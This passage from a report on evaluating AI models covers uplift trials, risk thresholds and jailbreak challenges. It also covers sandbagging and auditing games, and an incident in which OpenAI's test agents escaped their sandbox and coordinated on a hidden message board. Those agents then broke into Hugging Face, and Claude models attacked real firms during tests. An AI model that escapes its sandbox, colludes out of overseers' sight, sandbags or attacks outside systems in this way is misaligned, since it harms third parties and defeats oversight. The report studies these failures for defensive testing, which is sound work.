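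The researchers also compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models that a misuser could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but mostly by small margins. On most of the tests, an existing open model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what misusers could do in biology, but wouldn't substantially advance it.

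The researchers gave harmful training to gpt-oss but not to its rivals, which would probably have done better with the same training. The comparison therefore probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

There are two better reasons for caution. First, the study estimated what an attacker could do with the methods of 2025, but the weights will still be available when better methods exist. Second, comparing each release with the last one can justify a long series of models that each add "a little" to what misusers can do but together may add a lot. A team should therefore report how close a model is to a fixed level of danger as well as how it compares with its rivals, as OpenAI did here.

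Developers of closed models often skip this test. Meta did so for Muse Spark because it assumed that misusers would not have the weights. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary users but fails if someone steals the weights, so the mandate should specify whether the team considers attackers who do.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial directly tests whether a model helps people do laboratory work, which high scores on biology questions don't show. Testers give two groups the same resources, such as a search engine, but give only one group access to models, and then compare the results. Without the group that lacks models, testers can't tell how much people would have achieved with the other resources alone.

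For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges.

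The main result was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which was 5.2% with models (four people) and 6.6% without them (five people). These counts are too small to show that models don't help. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher rate.

The main result is inconclusive. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

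The researchers had expected many more people to finish, and planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. In-house teams will not run a laboratory trial with 640 novices before each release.

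### What the trial shows about smaller steps

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at individual tasks. Of those with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned ones, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would. The interval again includes both no effect and a substantial one. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but I don't think it should be treated as established.

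The participants' experiences help explain why the benefit wasn't larger. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Four in ten of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to them.

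The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory. It also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. Two of the funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

Anthropic's more recent exercises use newer models but a weaker design. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog post on Anthropic's November 2026 system card, thezvi quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for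 feasibility.

The time savings are estimates rather than measurements, and Hong and colleagues' trial gives some reason to distrust people's impressions of how much models help. Over the eight weeks, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped, while those with models became less convinced that models helped.

### From test results to a risk level

Developers assign a model a risk level by comparing results like these with capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make stronger safeguards necessary.

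| Threshold | What the model could do | Decisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 treated as reaching it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons | Neither model judged to reach it |
| OpenAI, High in biology | Give novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats | GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.2 reach it |
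| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | GPT-6 Astra reaches it |

No single test directly measures what a misuser could do with a model. OpenAI compares test scores with indicative thresholds, and GPT-Rosalind-6 passed three of the four for High after its scores were adjusted for refusals. Experts then have to judge what the scores mean. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. After more testing, OpenAI announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

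A Critical rating doesn't prevent a release. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development and call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement, with stronger protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections could also interrupt legitimate work. By late October, GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI suggests using to process invoices, had the same rating. Critical is OpenAI's highest rating, so it can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

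Anthropic's decisions on CB-2 involve even more judgment. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 called the decision much less clear than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. It also put Opus 5.5 below CB-2, because that model shared several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that the decision depended mostly on the model's poor strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance in exercises run by people.

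This kind of evidence is sensible, since replacing a rare expert takes more than answering exam questions, but it makes it hard to tell exactly where the threshold lies. The blogger thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed the decision. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of the threshold described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet.

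A model's rating can depend as much on the burden of proof as on the threshold. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk because Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. Anthropic was uncertain about Mythos 5.1 but rated it below its threshold. The models and thresholds differed, so neither company was necessarily wrong, but the two approaches could lead to opposite ratings from the same evidence. Before testing starts, a testing team should agree with executives on which results would cross the threshold and what happens if the evidence is unclear.

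### Models that suspect a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. That assumption may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model might be more careful than usual to refuse harmful requests, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are, or it might deliberately do badly, which would make it look less capable than it is.

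Meta searched Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs of suspicion during tests of qualities such as honesty and obedience to instructions. It found them much more often on public benchmarks than on internal ones, but its reported rates are inconsistent. Its summary gives 19.8% of samples on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones, while the detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%. The detailed figures are safer to quote because they closely match the average of the rates Meta lists for each benchmark, though that average gives small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. Pooling all the samples gives about 9.9% for the public benchmarks and 1.2% for the internal ones.

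One possible explanation is that Muse Spark's training data included material about the public benchmarks. Another is that the internal scenarios were more realistic. Either way, a team has good reason to keep some of its tests private.

Muse Spark sometimes behaved better when it wrote that it might be in a test. On one benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, it correctly declined 82% of the time when it wrote this and 57% when it didn't. Meta found significant differences in the same direction on two other benchmarks. It cautions that this doesn't prove suspicion caused the improvement, since the most obvious test questions may also be the easiest to handle well.

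These figures come from tests of behaviour. In Meta's chemical and biological tests, which measure dangerous ability, the rate at which a model said it suspected a test never exceeded 2.1%. That is reassuring, but all these rates are minimums because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Newer models seem to voice suspicion more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, did so more than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

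### Holding back and cheating

Meta also checked whether Muse Spark could hide its abilities. When testers told it to do badly on chemical and biological questions but answer everything else normally, its scores on those questions fell by about 32 percentage points, while its general knowledge scores barely moved. When testers also told it not to mention the instruction in its reasoning, an automated monitor still caught more than 90% of cases, with false alarms below 5%.

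It is harder to tell whether Muse Spark would underperform without being asked. Meta told the model that a strong performance could lead to restrictions or a shutdown, but did not ask it to do badly. Its scores fell significantly on two of six sets of questions. Meta nevertheless writes in its summary that underperformance "does not significantly surface" under pressure, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Muse Spark's main results are probably still sound, because the prompts were much more threatening than an ordinary test and its normal scores were in line with the trend for other models.

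Cheating, by contrast, makes a model look more able than it is. In the machine-learning test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes seemed to reuse memorized winning solutions from past competitions instead of working them out. Models may also look for answers outside the test environment, which can harm other people as well as skew the result.

Mender's team can guard against some of this by hiding its test in a copy of a real project, with ordinary bugs to fix and a history of changes by real programmers. It can then compare runs where Mender's output mentions a possible test with runs where it doesn't, and read the record of every surprisingly good or bad result before reporting a score.

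## What do structured challenge exercises add?

A structured challenge exercise is an adversarial test with a fixed target, agreed rules, a time limit and success criteria that the organisers set before it starts. Under Mender's mandate, testers spend 15 days per release searching wherever seems promising. In a structured exercise, they might freeze one version of Mender, plant a fake password in a practice project and give ten outsiders two weeks to make Mender send them the password.

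Settling these things in advance makes results comparable. If the outsiders need 40 hours to beat one version and 200 to beat the next, Mender has probably become harder to attack. If they find nothing, the organisers know how much effort went into the search. The result can also count against the developer. If everyone agreed beforehand that a stolen password means failure, the product group can't later dismiss the attack as unrealistic.

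The main drawback of these exercises is that they are narrow. Someone competing for a prize has little reason to report that Mender also reads file names, unless file names help to steal the password. Exercises also take weeks to prepare and grade, so they can't replace the open-ended search.

### Anthropic's jailbreak challenges

A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets a model to answer most or all of the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that this is the most worrying kind of jailbreak, because a novice building a weapon needs many correct, detailed answers in a row and can't tell which ones are wrong. They built a defence from classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, and invited outsiders to try to break a prototype.

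The researchers chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Each tried to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for harmful detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack got answered. The testers knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

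None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five.

This result was good, but the prototype could not have been sold because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refuses that much is also harder to trick. The grading had problems too. The most successful testers mostly reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or produced very long answers that gained points through length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the evaluation was the weakest part of the system.

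One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a programming error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it, and they did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable when evaluating the classifiers alone, but an attacker could still exploit the error, so the success criteria for such an exercise should cover the whole system.

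Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

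If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported a clean result. The result may have changed because of the extra time or because of the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day. Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, and because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

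### The January 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) tested four versions of the defence in similar challenges with eight questions. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that draws answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
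|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| The same, with a first stage that reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The last version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial, so this time the testers attacked a nearly usable product.

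The rates improve down the table, but the counts are small. If the last version had been as weak as the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it had been as good as the third version, they would have found one or none about 48% of the time. The exercise therefore provides moderate evidence that the newest defence is better than the oldest, but almost none about how the last three rank.

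Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions. It raised the top prize to $35,000, gave testers sample questions with marking guides, and replaced four of the eight questions. These changes probably helped the attackers, which makes the newer results a little more impressive, but nobody knows how much they helped. A team that improves its rules should also test the old version under the new rules.

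### What thousands of clean hours are worth

The rule of three applies to hours of testing as well as to prompts. If testers spend h hours without a success, and successes occur at a constant average rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/h per hour.

For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours of effort, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and used "over 3,000" as their headline figure. At 3,000 hours, the upper bound on the discovery rate is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Twenty-five people working full time put in 1,000 hours in a week, so the result doesn't rule out a group of that size finding one every week. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest version, so its bound is looser, at one per 580 hours, even though the defence is probably better.

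The public demonstration produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, a rate well within the prototype's bound. At that rate, a 3,000-hour programme would have a 44% chance of finding none. The comparison is rough because the questions and rules differed, but the two defences could be equally strong even though only the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak.

The bound also counts every hour equally. But finding a jailbreak takes practice, and the demonstration's successes all came at the end. An hour from a specialist with good software is worth far more than an hour from a curious beginner.

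The most serious limitation of a challenge exercise is that it doesn't show what people outside it could do. Participants in Anthropic's programme made 569,000 attempts on the third version in the table without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same version, using substantial effort and automated tools. A mandate should therefore require the team to describe the testers as well as count their hours.

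### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden trait in a model and another team tries to find it. The organisers know what the trait is, so they can use these models as controls for the testers' methods.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used the format to study sandbagging, where a model hides its capabilities. They took the idea from an earlier game by Marks and colleagues and added decoys. The red team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three were decoys that did not sandbag but looked suspicious. One switched languages mid-reasoning, one overused double negatives, and one was a small model padded to look like a large one.

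A referee enforced the rules. To win, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to both models that were sandbagging and no more than 50% to each model that wasn't, and support its judgments with evidence the referee could follow.

In the first phase, three or four people shared 160 working hours. They could read transcripts, write prompts and inspect the models' activations, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging and declared one of the two sandbagging models fit for release.

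In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. This was much more powerful, as training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team identified one sandbagger, which it had previously wanted to release, and cleared an honest model. But it also lost confidence in its only correct verdict from the first phase, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five. It ran out of time to try the training on every test, and later analysis suggests that the method would have exposed the second sandbagger too.

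Training also improved some of the honest models, so a better score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. A team that only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training for now to remove possible sandbagging. But the method needs examples of correct work, which may not exist for long, open-ended tasks.

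The AI Security Institute, the British government body where most of the researchers work, notes in its summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. An in-house team can have that access if its mandate provides it. Mender's mandate gives testers three versions of the system but no right to retrain any of them, so a model that deliberately failed its tests could go undetected. The mandate should add that right and enough days to use it.

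### How well does a real audit do?

Anthropic has also used an auditing game to test the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent probed all five models. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then read the agent's output and correctly classified all five within two hours.

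The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but that evidence disappeared when the agent condensed thousands of conversations into an overall report. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A manager who sees only the overall report could approve a model whose sabotage the agent had flagged, so a mandate should require a person to read the worst-scoring conversations in full.

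This was an easy test, as the work's title indicates. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and one of them wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. Bowman also knew that he was looking for saboteurs, unlike an auditor of an ordinary release.

Different testers can repeat a challenge exercise that has a fixed answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent found the hidden goal 42% of the time in a challenge that human research teams had attempted earlier. Such success rates depend heavily on the agent's tools and on how the target was built.

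In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI investigator's tools affect its ability to find hidden behaviours in other models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 models, using two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. These included the right answer 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

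Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. The same tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on those models. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training against confession.

Tools that inspect a model's internals did worse here than the best tools that use only its text, but the AI Security Institute found the opposite. Differences in the traits hidden in the models probably explain much of this. Testers can detect a model that flatters users by asking it enough varied questions in ordinary conversation, but a model that deliberately underperforms by copying a weaker model's mistakes shows little sign of it in its answers. A mandate should give the team access to both a model's internals and its text, because the team won't know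 in advance which kind of problem the model has.

### Large attack contests

An attack contest lets far more people test a model than any company employs to do so. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security firm Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 anonymous models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the model worked as a clerk with access to 100 patients' medical records, and the attacker tried to obtain another patient's file.

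Participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts. More than 62,000 of them, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. The reported success rate of 12.7% is higher because it is measured per session, and a session can include many attempts. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The organisers also took attacks that had worked on one model and replayed them on others. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues' later contest found a similar pattern with newer models. An in-house team that hears of a successful attack on a competitor's model should therefore try it on its own model that day.

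The organisers then picked 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one try per scenario, and most failed in nearly all of them with ten tries. The selection partly explains these figures, since many of the attacks had already succeeded against the same models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which are a fairer test because they had not been in the contest.

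A contest tests some models harder than others. OpenAI's o3 was added after participants had practised for weeks, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate. A developer comparing its model with others should check when each was added. Several companies entered unreleased models, which is a cheap way to get thousands of hours of attacks before a launch.

### Drills for the people who respond

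The exercises so far test models and their safeguards. Drills test whether staff notice an attack and do something useful about it.

In a tabletop drill, a facilitator describes an incident step by step and the staff explain what they would do. A drill for Mender might begin with a customer reporting on a Friday evening that one of its passwords has turned up on a public website. The facilitator asks who takes the call, who can switch Mender off, and who tells the other customers. The drill takes an afternoon and doesn't involve any real system. It is good for revealing cases where two managers each think the other has the authority to act, but people describe themselves as faster and calmer than they would be in a real incident.

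A red-against-blue drill is closer to a real attack. The testers attack a running copy of Mender while the blue team does its normal job without knowing the date of the attack. One senior person knows the date and can stop staff from calling the police. The criteria should be times and decisions, such as an alert within an hour, a blocked account within four hours, and a correct list of affected customers by the next morning.

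Anthropic said that in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly set off its classifiers and then update the defence, but its demonstration left out both steps. The newest version gives a rough idea of how much time staff would have to respond. Its only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so an attacker working at that pace would make around 3,400 attempts first. That is plenty of warning, but only if somebody reads the alerts, including at weekends. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, so the drill should include this.

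### Targets, rules and prizes that mislead

An easy target makes testers look better than they are. Taylor and colleagues held a trial game in which the red team made only a token effort, and the testers mostly succeeded by reading transcripts and writing prompts. The same methods failed badly in the real game. A company could run only the easy version and truthfully announce that its auditors had caught most of the planted models. The best protection is to have the targets built by people who want the testers to lose.

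An exercise's rules can exclude the attacks that matter most. Suppose Mender's exercise allows each participant one bug report, because that makes grading simpler. A real attacker could post five reports that are harmless individually but harmful together, and a clean result would not show that Mender can withstand this. Some exclusions are sensible. Taylor and colleagues barred the red team from training its models specifically to evade tools that read the models' internals, to find out whether simpler tricks would fool those tools. The report on an exercise should list every such rule beside the result.

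Prizes also affect what participants look for. Gray Swan's contest offered $171,800 in prizes, less than $3 per successful attack. It awarded some of this for speed and for the first success against a model, and some for the number of successful attacks. A participant with one working attack could therefore earn more by repeating it in other scenarios than by looking for a new one. Rewarding quantity suits an organiser who wants a large collection of examples, but it is a poor way to find new weaknesses.

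Anthropic instead raised its rewards for universal jailbreaks, cut them for attacks that answered only a few questions, and added 5% for each especially detailed answer. This gave testers a reason to keep improving attacks that partly worked. But an attack that answers only the most dangerous question earns little. In the prototype challenge, testers got an answer to the hardest question in four reports and to the easiest in more than 30, so a team using this scheme should offer a separate prize for the answer it least wants anyone to get.

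## How is the testing itself kept from doing harm?

Testers measure a model's full ability by switching off the safeguards that would hide it, so their most informative tests are also the most dangerous. If a chatbot without safeguards answers a dangerous question, the tester can lock away the answer, but an agent without safeguards can act on other people's computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did this to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public.

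### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. But agents sometimes need extra software, so the sandboxes could reach an internal OpenAI service that stored software packages. That service had its own internet connection, and the agents shared it.

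The timeline below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service. Others find such notes and start a message board. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the forbidden internet access. |
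| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity knocks out the package service. Staff find that someone has gained administrator control of it, and take it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| July 8 | Agents find a new way to leave messages and get back onto the internet. |
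| July 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and shares them. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible. |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face. They stop the tests and inform Hugging Face. |
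| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

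The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They also attacked OpenAI and gained administrator access to a research cluster there. A few agents refused to take part, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

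### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete as instructed. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked. OpenAI had also trained models to cooperate with other agents on shared tasks, which it believes taught them to look for help where nobody had offered any.

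OpenAI mainly attributes the attack on Hugging Face to cheating, as agents searched online for solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to read their records and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way.

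OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI also describes the agents' worry about the grader, and the two accounts are compatible. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped this attack. Removing the impossible tasks, or giving an agent credit for reporting that a task is impossible, would help more. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely in such cases.

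Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices, on dates OpenAI chose. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The researchers had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They caught some of its errors and expect they missed others. Their broad account is probably sound, since they traced many messages back to the agents that wrote them, but the finer details of the agents' aims are less certain.

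### Who noticed, and what they did about it

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had warnings too, but missed some and did not act on others. Staff who investigated the June 27 alert had worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board, but eight days later the leaders responsible for responding to the outage did not know the board existed.

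OpenAI also removed more protection than the test required. It had good reason to switch off the classifiers, which would have blocked the tasks, but much less reason to run the test without its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and flags signs of trouble. Reading an agent's reasoning does not lower its score. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The events of June 27 also show that an alert alone would not have been enough.

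In later experiments, OpenAI gave the model the instructions and supporting software that customers get. The model's tendency to attack computers outside the test could then fall to less than a hundredth of its previous level. These preliminary experiments suggest that testers can keep some safeguards in place. An instruction to stay within bounds does not make a model worse at finding flaws in software, and if it stops the model from cheating, the score becomes more accurate.

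### Other escapes and the supplier they shared

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All three incidents involved test environments built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed.

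In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

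Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than a model failure. This is mostly fair for the research model, which attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but did not stop for that reason in any of them. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but rightly warns against reading much into three incidents.

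Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular emphasised that these cases were not sandbox escapes or sophisticated attacks. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* adds that Irregular lists Google as a customer, but this does not show that a Google model did the same.

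A more careful setup would have prevented the incidents at Irregular. Before each test, someone could have tried to reach an outside website from inside the environment and called off the test if the page loaded. But in the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents forced their way out of OpenAI's own sandbox through previously unknown flaws. Against agents that can find such flaws, a company also has to assume that its sandbox will fail and plan for what happens next.

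### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of that testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, his office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

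TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the suit alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the figure comes from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office, and that the incidents are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been much less serious than the Hugging Face attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

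California wants a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models. It also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the order and the claim on profits are probably the bigger threats.

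OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on any of the claims.

Testing teams should expect lawyers to read their records. A file showing that staff saw a warning and continued the test could be very damaging. Writing less down would make the next escape harder to stop, though some managers may favor it to reduce the legal risk. A mandate can deal with the problem better by making someone responsible for answering each warning.

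### Rules for the people who test

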